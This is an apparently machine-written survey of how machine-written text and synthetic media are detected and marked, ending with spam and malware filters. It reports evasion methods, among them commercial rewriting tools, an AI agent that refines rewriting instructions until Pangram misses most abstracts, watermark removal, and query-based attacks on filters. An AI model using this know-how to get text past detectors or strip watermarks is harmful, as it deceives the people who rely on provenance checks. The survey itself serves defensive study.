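To see how much larger, define the overlap of two distributions as the sum of √(p_human · p_machine) over all possible texts. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they share nothing. The calculation for a TV of 0.2 then has four steps:

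1. The overlap for one passage is at most √(1 − TV²) = √0.96, or about 0.98.
2. Overlaps multiply when passages are independent, so for 100 passages the overlap is at most 0.96⁵⁰, or about 0.13.
3. TV is always at least 1 minus the overlap, so the combined TV is at least 0.87.
4. The best detector's AUROC is at least (1 + TV)/2, or about 0.93.

With 200 passages, the AUROC is at least 0.99. The number of passages needed grows roughly as 1/TV², so if TV halves, the detector needs about four times as many. In one experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

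Independence means that, once the source is known, one passage provides no information about the next. The posts of a social media account, Chakraborty and colleagues' example, may be fairly close to independent. The sentences of a single essay rarely are, because they share a topic, a line of argument and often a prompt, so an unusual feature in one tends to recur in others. If the first passage determines all the rest, 100 passages are no more useful than one and the limit stays at 0.68. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their proof to dependent passages, but the stronger the dependence, the more passages the detector needs. The student may also have written half of the essay, in which case the sentences don't all have the same source.

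Both results describe an ideal detector that knows exactly how likely each text is to come from a person or a machine. Real detectors have to learn this from examples, and they can fail badly even when TV is close to 1.

### A test of commercial detectors

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an older open-source one at the University of Chicago. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and had four language models each write a matching set. They also put the machine text through StealthGPT, a commercial tool that rewrites text to make it seem human. The ranges below cover different genres, different models or both:

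| Detector | Human text flagged | Machine text missed | Missed after rewriting | Missed if at most 0.5% of human text may be flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% | 0–5% | 0.1–0.4% |
| OriginalityAI | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | 2–21% | 0.8–23% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% | 26–77% | 100% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 31–78% | 0.5–51% | 15–95% | Over 99% |

The first two columns of results make the detectors look slightly better than they are, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds that worked best on these same passages. GPTZero completely fails the stricter test in the last column because nearly all its scores are close to 0 or 1. About 0.7% of human passages apparently get the top score, so it can flag fewer of them only by flagging nothing.

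Pangram did very well, but the human passages came from public collections of news, reviews and old novels, and Masrour and colleagues list the same kinds of text among their training data. The detector might wrongly flag human writing more often when it differs from the training data. Pangram also did worse on short texts, flagging up to 2.5% of human passages under 50 words, depending on the genre.

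Jabarian and Imas don't expect their results to stay accurate, because detectors, language models and rewriting tools keep changing. They recommend regular public audits, similar to regulators' stress tests of banks.

### Training detectors on rewritten text

Papers that set out to defeat detectors usually succeed, as when Sadasivan and colleagues cut the AUROC of one type of detector from 0.965 to 0.252 with little loss of text quality. Detectors' owners can respond by adding rewritten text to their training data. Masrour and colleagues did this with the output of several rewriting tools, then tested the result on student essays. The thresholds in this comparison let each detector flag 5% of human essays:

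| Detector | Machine essays caught | Caught after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 99.7% | 60.0% |
| Binoculars | 94.2% | 28.2% |
| Pangram Labs, no rewritten text in training | 100% | 95.7% |
| Pangram Labs, with rewritten text | 100% | 98.3% |

Even without training on rewritten text, the detector caught 95.7% of it, so the extra examples made only a modest difference here. At the default thresholds, they raised detection from 73% to 97%, but the share of human essays flagged also rose, from 0.3% to 3.4%. Part of the gain therefore came from flagging all text more often.

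Masrour and colleagues built a rewriting tool to evade their own detector, but the detector still caught 93.2% of the tool's output at the default threshold. The tool also made the text worse, since GPT-4o rated the rewritten version more fluent only 14% of the time. These results are encouraging, but they come from a single round of attack carried out by the detector's vendor.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, trained an attacker and a detector together. The attacker learns to alter machine text so that it passes as human, and the detector learns to classify the text correctly both before and after alteration. Both update at every step, so the detector trains on easy alterations first and harder ones later. In the final tests, 5.5% of attempts succeeded on average across all the attacks, compared with 45.2% against an ordinary trained classifier.

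Joint training produced a detector that resisted most other attacks, but the attacker trained alongside it still succeeded 46% of the time, down from 97% against the ordinary classifier.

### False alarms on altered human text

These success rates measure only how often machine text passes as human, so a detector that flagged everything would score perfectly. RADAR is an earlier detector that also trained against a paraphrasing model. In Li and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing got past it only 2% of the time, the lowest rate for any detector. But at its default threshold, RADAR also flagged 52% of the human-written student essays that Masrour and colleagues used.

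*Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) applies the same alterations to human and machine text. People's writing is often changed too, for example by grammar correction or by reformatting that leaves invisible characters behind. Shill and Nandi set nine non-commercial detectors to flag about 1% of unaltered human text. After some alterations that a reader wouldn't notice, several detectors flagged most of the human text, and in the worst cases all of it.

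A better detector could be more prone to errors on altered text. Switching one detector to stronger language models made it more accurate on ordinary text but raised its false positive rate under one alteration from 2% to 99.9%. Cleaning up the text before scoring solved the problem for invisible characters and extra spaces, but no such fix exists when the words have changed.

The same tests show why AUROC can mislead. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks machine text above human text across all thresholds, but a cautious user would choose a threshold that flags very little human text. After an older tool paraphrased the machine text, the AUROC of Binoculars rose from 0.854 to 0.935, but its detection rate at the threshold that flags 1% of human text fell from 74% to 68%.

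### A yearly contest

*Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) describes *Voight-Kampff*, a competition in which some teams submit machine text meant to pass as human and others submit detectors, with the two sides taking turns. The best text fooled the detectors 5% of the time in 2024 and 65% of the time in 2025.

Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, tested whether detectors could catch up with methods for evading them. They trained a detector on text produced with the winning methods of 2025, and at most 2.5% of such text then evaded it. Using the old winning method even made text easier to detect than leaving it unchanged.

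But the hardened detector remained weak on styles that its training data hardly covered. In one such style, 80% of the text passed as human. Galat and Rizoiu then added about 1,000 human passages in a similar style to the training data. They predicted that this would cut the rate to 20% or less, but it rose to 85%. In a second unfamiliar style, 65% of the text passed the retrained detector as human.

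They think the patch failed because it taught the detector that people write in this style but included no machine imitations of it. Adding labelled imitations might work better, as it did for the 2025 methods, but the detector's owners would first have to know which style to imitate.

Some of the results also resemble the cycle of tricks and patches described in the case for cycling. Detectors without the extra training caught about 81% of text in the first style but missed 69% to 93% of text in some other styles, which the patched detector nearly always caught. Using both kinds of detector together would therefore cover many of the gaps, but the second style got past both. These tests used one language model and 20 topics, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

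### How detectors go out of date

Ren and colleagues studied three changes that can make a detector less accurate after its release: new rewriting tools, new language models and changes in human writing.

In one study of rewriting, an AI agent developed instructions for rewriting scientific abstracts to get past a particular detector. With Pangram as the target, the detection rate fell from 96% to 27%. Pangram did far worse here than in the Chicago test, where the rewriting tool was an existing product not designed around Pangram. It also did worse than in the test by Masrour and colleagues, probably partly because the agent could keep revising its instructions after seeing the detector's verdicts.

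Ren and colleagues trained their own detector, let the agent defeat it, and then retrained it with the agent's rewritten text added to the training data under correct labels. They repeated this process, and the agent needed more attempts in later rounds but always succeeded. In the third and last round, the retrained detector caught only 49% of the new text.

New models can cause a similar drop without anyone trying to evade detection. After GPT 5.4 came out in March 2026, Pangram identified only 34% of the model's abstracts as wholly or partly machine-written, although it was nearly perfect on older models. An update in May largely fixed this. Pangram Labs reported a detection rate of 99.5% for GPT 5.4 at the time. Ren and colleagues suggest differences in text length or prompts might explain the gap.

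### Adapting without labels

One proposed remedy is to keep training the detector on the texts that people submit for checking, even though nobody knows which of these are human-written. The training also uses a set of texts known to be human-written, and the detector must accept all of these while flagging as many submissions as possible. Human submissions resemble the known human texts, so the detector can't flag them without also flagging texts it has to accept. It can flag submissions that look different, even if they come from a tool or model that is new to the detector.

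This works best when many people use the same few tools, because their texts then share features. Ren and colleagues mention two professors who asked students to admit to using AI without permission. An unusually large share of the replies contained the phrase "sincerely apologize", which suggested that many students had used AI to write their apologies.

The results were good:

| Test | Detector trained only on labelled text | Detector that adapted |
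|---|---|---|
| Rewritten text, first round | 27% (Pangram) | 93% |
| Rewritten text, last round | 49% | 99% |

When the text came from a new language model, the adapting detector did about as well as one trained on labelled text from that model. Its advantage comes from adapting after the generator changes, as with the spam filters that Zrnic and colleagues analysed. The agent could defeat the same type of detector if the detector hadn't yet seen any submissions from the latest attack.

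The adapting detector still made too many false accusations to judge individual writers. In the last round, its accuracy on an even mix of human and machine sentences was 94.4%. Since it caught 99% of the machine sentences, it must have flagged about 10% of the human ones. The retrained detector's false positive rate was about the same. (Pangram flagged almost no human text, but it judged whole abstracts, which are easier than single sentences.)

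A verdict could also depend on what other people submitted at the same time, which would be hard to explain to an accused student. The method seems better suited to estimating how much machine-written text a website or journal receives.

If most rewritten text came to match human writing, adapting the detector would fail too. Ren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Pangram caught only 3% of the output of models fine-tuned to imitate particular authors. This shows that a fixed detector may miss nearly all such text. It doesn't prove that the text was indistinguishable from human writing, since a detector trained on examples of it might have done better.

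### When human writing changes

The method also assumes that the known human texts still represent how people write. This is hard to check for recent years, because almost any new text might be partly machine-written. Ren and colleagues therefore looked at an earlier decade, when practically all scientific writing was still human. They trained detectors on human abstracts from 2010 and machine-written versions of them, then tested the detectors on abstracts from each year up to 2020.

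The share of human sentences that an ordinary detector recognised as human fell from 85.9% to 73.4%. A widely used method for estimating how much of a collection is machine-written attributed 2.3% of sentences from 2010 and 15.1% of sentences from 2020 to machines, although the true figure was close to zero in both years. Studies that use such methods to track the spread of AI writing may therefore mistake ordinary changes in language for AI use.

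Adaptation also helped here with the roles reversed, when the detector started from known machine text and learned from an unlabelled mixture of current texts. It recognised about 90% of human sentences in both 2010 and 2020. Ren and colleagues trained detectors on data from 2020 and applied them to later abstracts. The ordinary detectors estimated a rise in AI use more than three times as large as the adapting one did. Pangram's estimate was close to the adapting detector's, so a large, regularly updated detector may work well enough for now.

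But this version of the method was worse at catching machine text, and it needs up-to-date machine examples. If human and machine writing both change, neither set of labelled examples will match current texts. People also pick up habits from the AI text they read, which could reduce the total variation distance between human and machine writing.

New examples of human writing would help, but they are expensive. A detector's owners can pay people to write, but they would have to make sure the writers didn't use AI, and paid writing may differ from what students or scientists produce. A watermark avoids this problem because detecting it doesn't require knowing how people currently write.

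## Synthetic images, audio and video, and marking at the source

Detectors of synthetic media have far more data than detectors of text, since a five-second video can contain 150 frames of nearly a million pixels each. Yet detectors that scored almost perfectly on laboratory tests often do little better than chance on newer fakes, or on the media that people share. The alternative is marking at the source, where the company that runs a generator attaches a hidden mark or a signed record to whatever it produces.

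### What detectors rely on

Some clues are visible, such as oily-looking skin, malformed hands or lips that don't match the speech. Detectors built on AI models that interpret pictures may also flag scenes that make no sense. The detector in *SPARED* (2026) rejected a supposed photograph of 1930s Shanghai because a woman in it was holding a smartphone.

Other clues are statistical traces of the generator's design. Many image and video models first create a compressed version of a picture and then decode it to full size, which can leave faint patterns in the pixels. *VAE Rhythm* (2026) uses the traces this decoding leaves over the course of a video.

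A generator with a different design may leave different traces, so a detector trained on one family of generators can fail on the next. Later processing of a file can also damage the traces. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) lists compression, social media re-encoding, screen capture and video calls as threats to them.

Misleading clues in the training data add to the problem. If the real images in a collection are more heavily compressed than the fakes, a detector can score well just by recognising compression. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes how differences in compression and resolution distorted results on GenImage, a benchmark of millions of images.

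### Detectors meet new video generators

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on 2,420 fake videos, made with seven recent generators to match 271 real clips of a person speaking. The detectors had been trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The one that did best on an earlier benchmark fell from an AUROC of 0.943 there to 0.498 on the new videos, no better than guessing. The highest AUROC any detector reached on the new videos was 0.697.

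Student volunteers recognised 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real clips, but they and the detectors had trouble with different videos. The students caught 76.5% of the fakes made with Grok Imagine 1.0, while eight of the nine detectors did worse than chance on them. When LTX 2.3 animated the first frame of a real clip, the students called the result fake 25.2% of the time, about as often as they did real clips. The detectors did better than chance on these videos, with AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.84.

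Shykula and colleagues also retrained the best detector on a small set of videos from a single newer generator. This table shows its AUROC on four commercial generators, and its average over all seven:

| Fakes in the training data | Grok Imagine 1.0 | Kling 3.0 | Veo 3.1 | Wan 2.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 0.665 | 0.710 | 0.766 | 0.883 | 0.760 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 0.968 | 0.699 | 0.956 | 0.931 | 0.823 |
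| Wan 2.2 | 0.885 | 0.506 | 0.805 | 0.878 | 0.766 |
| LTX 2.3 | 0.747 | 0.655 | 0.730 | 0.743 | 0.723 |

Newer training data can therefore help a lot, but the benefit is hard to predict. Training on Wan 2.2 videos didn't even improve detection of Wan 2.6, a later model from the same company. Two months after *DF26* appeared, the detector in *VAE Rhythm* averaged 0.830 on the four commercial generators and three models that weren't in the benchmark.

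### Media found in circulation

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that social media users and visitors to a free detection website had flagged as suspicious in 2024. They tested three open-source detectors for each medium, then retrained them on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. These are the AUROC scores:

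| Medium | Detectors' original tests | Media in circulation | After retraining | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.56–0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 0.99–1.00 | 0.43–0.58 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.94–0.99 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.56–0.73 | 0.90 |

After retraining, the best open-source detectors for video and audio roughly matched the best commercial ones, so the companies' advantage may come mostly from their training data. But the test fakes came from the same year as the retraining data, so the results don't show how long the improvement would last.

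*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found similar results for political fakes in a test on 232 images and 173 videos from social media. The best academic detectors reached an AUROC of about 0.75 on images and 0.74 on video. Four commercial tools exceeded 0.94 on images, but none exceeded 0.78 on video. GPT-5, a general AI model, scored 0.97 on images and 0.85 on video, but published fact-checks may have helped because such models can search the web.

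Accuracy figures on this collection are easy to misread because most of the items are fake. A program that called everything fake would have been correct on about 86% of the images and 82% of the videos. Only four commercial tools did better on images, and none did on video.

False alarms are also a serious problem. In *CivicBench* (2026), published detectors at their normal thresholds flagged between 10.6% and 37.0% of real political clips as fake. Sharing can also make fakes harder to catch. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) simulated sharing by re-encoding clips, shrinking them, lowering the frame rate and adding a news badge. As these changes accumulated, detectors based on language models increasingly labeled every clip as real.

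### Do forensic experts do better?

Chandra and colleagues estimate that forensic analysts would be right at least 90% of the time, which no commercial detector in their test achieved. They inferred this from a recheck of a tenth of the items, in which the leader of their labelling team disagreed with 6.6% of the video labels, 7.9% of the audio labels and 9% of the image labels. The estimate may be too high, because two analysts can agree and both be wrong, and because the team left out items it couldn't label. Some audio labels also depended partly on commercial detectors, which probably inflates those detectors' scores on audio.

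The analysts had information that the detectors lacked. They looked for original footage, read fact-checkers' reports and compared clips with full-length recordings. Experts probably do better than detectors, but largely because they use outside evidence. Nobody could research every uploaded video this thoroughly.

### Detectors as a training signal

A published detector can also help improve generators, because its score can serve as a training reward. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RealGen*, trained an image generator this way to make its pictures more realistic. A detector not used in the training gave the generator's images an average "real" score of 14.9 out of 100 before training and 31.7 afterwards. Training against other detectors had therefore made the images harder for this one to recognise, though it still classified most of them as fake. When GPT-5 compared the images with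 real photographs, it chose the generated image as more realistic in 43% of cases, up from 13% before training.

Detector owners can use the same loop. In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) used a generator to produce images that fooled their detector, then retrained the detector on them. The detector's average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose by 14.6% in the first round, 1.3% in the second and 0.7% in the third. The shrinking gains could mean that the loop was nearing a stable point, or only that the generator, the old Stable Diffusion 1.4, had run out of new variations.

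In *SPARED*, rounds of this kind raised a detector's score by 7.4 points, compared with 2.2 points for longer training alone. But with one altered version of the training data, a round made the detector worse.

### How a text watermark works

A language model often has several good choices for the next word. After "The weather today was cold and", both "grey" and "overcast" would do, and a random number normally decides. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude's watermark replaces this random number with one computed from a secret key and the few preceding words. The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and which runs a small tournament between candidate words. A simplified version with one round has four steps:

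1. The model draws two candidates for the next token, using its ordinary probabilities.
2. The key and the preceding tokens determine which half of the vocabulary counts as marked at this position.
3. If only one candidate is marked, the model uses it. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random.
4. To test a text later, someone with the key works out the marked half at each position and counts the marked tokens.

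The marked half keeps changing, so the method favors no word overall. In text written without the key, about 50% of tokens are marked by chance. In watermarked text, when the two candidates differ, at least one of them is marked 75% of the time. If they differ at 40% of positions, the expected share of marked tokens is 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 50% = 60%.

The longer the text, the less likely it is that unmarked writing would reach 60% by chance. The last column of this table supposes that someone has replaced half of the tokens, which lowers the share to 55%:

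| Length in tokens | Unmarked texts with at least 60% marked | Unmarked texts with at least 55% marked |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 35 | 1 in 5 |
| 200 | 1 in 350 | 1 in 11 |
| 400 | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 39 |
| 800 | 1 in 120 million | 1 in 380 |

A test that flags any 200-token text with at least 120 marked tokens therefore has a false positive rate of about 0.3%. It also misses nearly half of the watermarked texts, because many fall slightly below their expected 60%. At 800 tokens, a threshold of 55% has about the same false positive rate and misses very few unedited watermarked texts. Editing weakens the watermark more than the table suggests, because changing a word also changes which of the words just after it count as marked.

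If the test counts repeated phrases only once, the false positive rate depends on the randomness of the key, not on how a person writes. But the watermark works only where the model can choose between different words. If the two candidates are always the same, as they might be after "2 + 2 =", the share stays at 50%. Short texts, exact facts and most computer code therefore carry little or no signal.

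Anthropic cites a trial in which Google DeepMind used the watermark for some Gemini users and found no significant difference in their ratings, although some critics object that any influence on word choice must make the writing worse. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that a co-chair of the European code on marking expects quality to suffer only in very short texts, and that the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

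### Watermarks in images and signed records

Image watermarks are usually small changes to the pixels. One common design trains two networks together, an encoder that hides a string of bits in the picture and a decoder that reads it back. During training, the developers crop, compress and recolour the marked pictures before the decoder reads them, so the networks learn a mark that survives such changes. The two networks co-adapt toward a shared goal rather than against each other. Watermarks for audio and video can work in a similar way.

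Suppose the mark has 48 bits and the test requires at least 40 to match. An unmarked picture would match each bit half the time, so it would pass about once in 600,000 tests. This assumes that the decoder reads random bits from unmarked pictures, which developers have to check.

Signed provenance records describe a picture's origin without altering the picture. They follow an open standard called C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera or program computes a hash, a short code that changes if the content changes. It puts the hash in a record with details such as the tool used, then signs the record with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed the record, and recompute the hash to confirm that the content hasn't changed. Editing software that supports the standard adds a new signed record that refers to the earlier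 one.

A record signed by a trusted company is very hard to forge without the company's private key, but it is easy to lose. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that format conversion, re-saving and screenshots can strip it. A valid record also doesn't prove that a scene is real, because a genuine camera can photograph a fake image on a screen.

### What marking needs

Marking depends first on developers' cooperation. About 190 organisations had signed the European code by the end of July 2026, according to Search Engine Journal, and those that agreed to mark their models' output include Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had earlier dropped a plan to watermark text after nearly 30% of surveyed ChatGPT users said they would use it less. Even with broad agreement, people who run an openly released model on their own computers can often leave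 the watermark out.

The mark also has to survive editing. Anthropic expects its text watermark to survive light changes but not a complete rewrite. According to CREATe, a copyright research centre, a developer released a tool within weeks of the watermark's announcement and said it could remove the mark.

Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under certain assumptions, no watermark can withstand someone who can keep altering an item and can tell whether its quality has suffered. After enough changes, the result is almost independent of the original, so a test that rarely flags unmarked items will rarely flag it either. The proof doesn't rule out watermarks that survive ordinary cropping, compression or light editing, and it doesn't show that removal is always easy.

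Finally, someone has to check for the mark, and each company has its own key, so Claude's test can't identify text from another company's model. The test is also available only to selected organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and the media. Wider access would help readers, but it would also let anyone trying to remove a watermark check whether they had succeeded. Signed records avoid this conflict because checking them doesn't require a secret key. Most people will probably see either kind of mark only if social media platforms display it.

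Supporters of marking reply that it can be useful even if determined people avoid it. Suppose a website receives equal numbers of real and synthetic images, 90% of the synthetic ones come from generators that add marks, and 80% of those marks survive. The site can then label 72% of the synthetic images with very few false alarms. Of the images without a surviving mark, 22% are synthetic, compared with 50% of all the images.

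This is a good reason to mark images, but not to trust unmarked ones. The remaining 22% would include most of the fakes whose makers deliberately avoided marks, and these may be the most harmful. Lin and colleagues warn that labels could falsely reassure people about unlabeled content.

### The European Union's duty to mark

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. The transition period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December. Content in circulation before August doesn't need a mark, as the law firm Cobalt explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

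Organisations that use these systems have a separate duty to label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. Some text that a person has reviewed is exempt.

The code, which the European Commission published in June, is voluntary and adds no obligations to the law. It calls for marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible", so companies don't have to invent a mark that nobody can remove. The Commission plans to review the code at least every two years as marking and detection methods change.

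Anthropic now lists text watermarks for all its current models and several older ones, though the mark may be unreliable on some of them when developers change certain settings. The final deadline has only just passed, so it is too early to know how many other companies comply, or how many of their marks survive when people share the content.

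## Spam filters and malware detectors

Email providers and antivirus companies have spent decades fighting spammers and malware writers who watch their verdicts and adapt. Both contests continue, but email is still usable. The history of these contests shows what has kept filters and detectors useful, and how much of that the owners of a reward model can copy.

### From word lists to learned filters

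A marketing representative sent the first spam email in 1978, advertising a new computer to about 400 people on the Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet. By 1998 spam made up about 10% of all email, according to *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007). The share had passed two thirds by 2005, when *Stopping Spam* (Goodman, Heckerman and Rounthwaite, 2005) described the problem, and reached as much as 80% by 2007. That year *Damn Spam* (Specter, 2007) put the total at more than 100 billion messages a day.

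Only a small fraction of this spam reached people's inboxes. When spam is 10% of email, an unfiltered mailbox gets one spam message for every nine legitimate ones. At 80%, it gets 36 for every nine. A filter in 2007 therefore had to stop about 97% of spam to keep an inbox as clean as an unfiltered one in 1998.

The simplest filters blocked messages that contained certain words. Spammers responded with altered spellings such as "V1agra", which could fool basic word-blocking software, as Computerworld's *Uh-oh* reported. In 1997, Heckerman and other researchers at Microsoft began to train filters on examples instead, using naive Bayes, the word-scoring method that Dalvi and colleagues later tested. For Microsoft's first shipped filter, 20 users labelled their own mail by hand, and the company didn't update the filter for many months. Words such as "free" and "money" remained good signs of spam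 for a long time. But once trained filters were widely used, spammers learned which words to avoid and which innocent ones to add.

Microsoft's email service, Hotmail, responded by asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message they had received. Newer learning methods let through half as much spam as naive Bayes and could build a new filter from more than a million messages in about an hour.

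Hotmail's figures show that spammers reacted selectively to filters. In 2003, 5% of spam hid words from filters by encoding letters in an unusual way. This trick was easy to detect because legitimate mail hardly ever uses it. After filters began to look for it, it fell to zero by 2004. Over the same period, a disguise that was harder to detect rose from 7% of spam to 15%.

Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman weren't sure whether spam was becoming harder to filter or spammers were just rotating between techniques. In tests on real email, filters did about equally well on old and new mail. But filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on spam only a few weeks older, and spammers adapted to some of Hotmail's new techniques within a week. These results roughly fit the idea that spammers were rotating between techniques, but they would also fit a steady supply of new tricks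 that are no harder to detect than the old ones.

### Learning a filter from its verdicts

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knew exactly how the filter worked. In practice, a spammer can open an account with an email provider, send test messages to that account and see which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek worked out how much someone could learn this way in *Adversarial Learning* (2005).

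Lowd and Meek study an adversary who starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and who can ask for a verdict on any other. Each departure from the ideal sales pitch makes a message less useful to the adversary. The adversary needs to find an accepted message that is almost as useful as the best accepted one, but doesn't have to reconstruct the whole filter. Lowd and Meek ask whether this is possible with a number of queries that grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem, for example as the square or cube of the number of features.

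For filters that add up a weight for each feature, as naive Bayes does, the answer is largely yes:

- If the features are continuous quantities, the adversary can get as close to the lowest cost as it likes.
- If each feature is either present or absent, as words are, and all changes cost the same, the adversary can always find a message that costs at most twice the minimum.

The guarantee for words is surprising because Lowd and Meek also prove that working out whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete. The adversary succeeds with only partial knowledge of the filter. Some evaluators resist this kind of learning. For example, if a filter accepted only two particular messages, an adversary who knew one could find the other only by luck or exhaustive search, but such a filter would be unusable for email.

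Lowd and Meek then simulated the attack on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. One used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which chooses the weights that best predict the labels. In at least half of the successful runs, the disguise changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed, and the worst disguise changed 50% more. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the available word list. The search failed at the first step in 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy.

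A companion paper by Lowd and Meek, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many innocent words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through:

| What the spammer could use | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Public collections of text | 112 | 149 |
| Verdicts on about 3,000 to 4,300 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Verdicts on about 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

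On unaltered mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But it gave some words very large weights, so a spammer who could find those words needed fewer of them to get a message through. A company that compared the two filters only on unaltered mail would have chosen the one that was easier to defeat with queries.

### Retraining and its limits

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. When they added words to spam, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% to 87% less of it, and the maximum entropy filter blocked more than 99% less. After retraining on examples of the altered spam, both filters blocked at least 99.8% as much as before the attack. However, the simulated spammers kept using the word lists they had compiled against the old filters. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that owners can retrain a filter faster than spammers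 can find new words.

Retraining also gives spammers some influence over the filter, because their messages become part of its training data. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes tests in which adding common words to spam made a filter suspicious of those words, so it blocked more legitimate mail. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson and colleagues found that someone who controlled 1% of the training messages could make a learned filter unusable. One of the two defences they tried greatly reduced the damage.

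Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, call repeatedly retraining a filter on newly labelled messages a weak solution, since spammers adapt quickly and labels are expensive. They propose repeatedly simulating the spammer's response to the filter, adding the simulated messages to the training data and retraining. If this process converges, it minimises an upper bound on the filter's loss against the simulated spammer. The value of this guarantee depends on how closely the simulated spammer matches real ones, although the method still worked in their experiments when the simulated spammer differed from the one in the test.

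### Evidence about the sender

Because spammers can easily change a message's wording, email providers also began to judge messages by where they came from. Shared blacklists, most of them updated hourly, blocked internet addresses that had sent spam. Some spammers responded by sending tens of millions of messages from one address before the next update. Others rented infected home computers, which at least one supplier offered for $3 a month each.

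Spammers could easily fake the address in the "From" line, so providers introduced ways for a receiving server to check that a message really came from the domain it named. One of these standards, Sender ID, dated from 2004, and by 2007 almost 40% of legitimate email complied with it. At first, spammers adopted it even faster than legitimate senders did, by registering new domains and authenticating their own spam. Authentication was never meant to prove that a sender was honest, but it prevents spammers from using the reputation of a bank or a shop, and a newly registered domain has no good reputation of its own.

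Since February 2024, Gmail and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their mail and keep their rate of spam complaints low. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Outsiders cannot easily check such figures, and even the provider can count only the missed spam it later recognises, for example from users' reports.

Language models weaken the spam defences that depend on wording. Many providers compare new messages with known spam, but a model can write a different message for every recipient and avoid the stock phrases that word-based filters have learned. A model can't give a new domain a good history or stop recipients from complaining, so providers will probably have to rely more on those signals. That may make it harder for honest new senders to reach people.

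### Malware that changes its form

Antivirus products originally relied on signatures, patterns that identify known malicious files. Malware authors responded with code that changes from copy to copy, so a signature for one copy may not match the next. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) explains that products now combine signatures with more general rules and learned classifiers. Some also use behavioural detection, which monitors what a program does when it runs, since malware that changes its code still has to steal files or contact its owner.

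Malware authors can query detectors too. *Trident* (2026) notes that they often submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services and revise them until no product detects them. The best known of these services, VirusTotal, checks each file with about 70 antivirus products. It helps defenders share information, but it also gives attackers the kind of verdicts that Lowd and Meek's spammer had to collect by sending test messages.

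### How quickly malware classifiers decay

*TESSERACT* (2018) measured how well Android malware classifiers work when nobody updates them. The researchers trained three classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from each month of 2015 and 2016. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier catches most malware and most of the apps it flags are malicious. The three classifiers averaged 0.58, 0.32 and 0.64 over the two years.

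Earlier tests had made malware classifiers look better, partly because they mixed apps from different years, so a classifier could learn from malware newer than the malware it was tested on. Some tests also contained far too much malware, up to 86% of apps in one case, although the researchers estimate the real share at about 10%.

They then retrained the two weaker classifiers every month. In this table, the researchers labelled either all the new apps or only those the classifier was least sure about:

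| Apps labelled over two years | Average per day | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 709 (1%) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 7,189 (10%) | 10 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 71,988 (all) | 99 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

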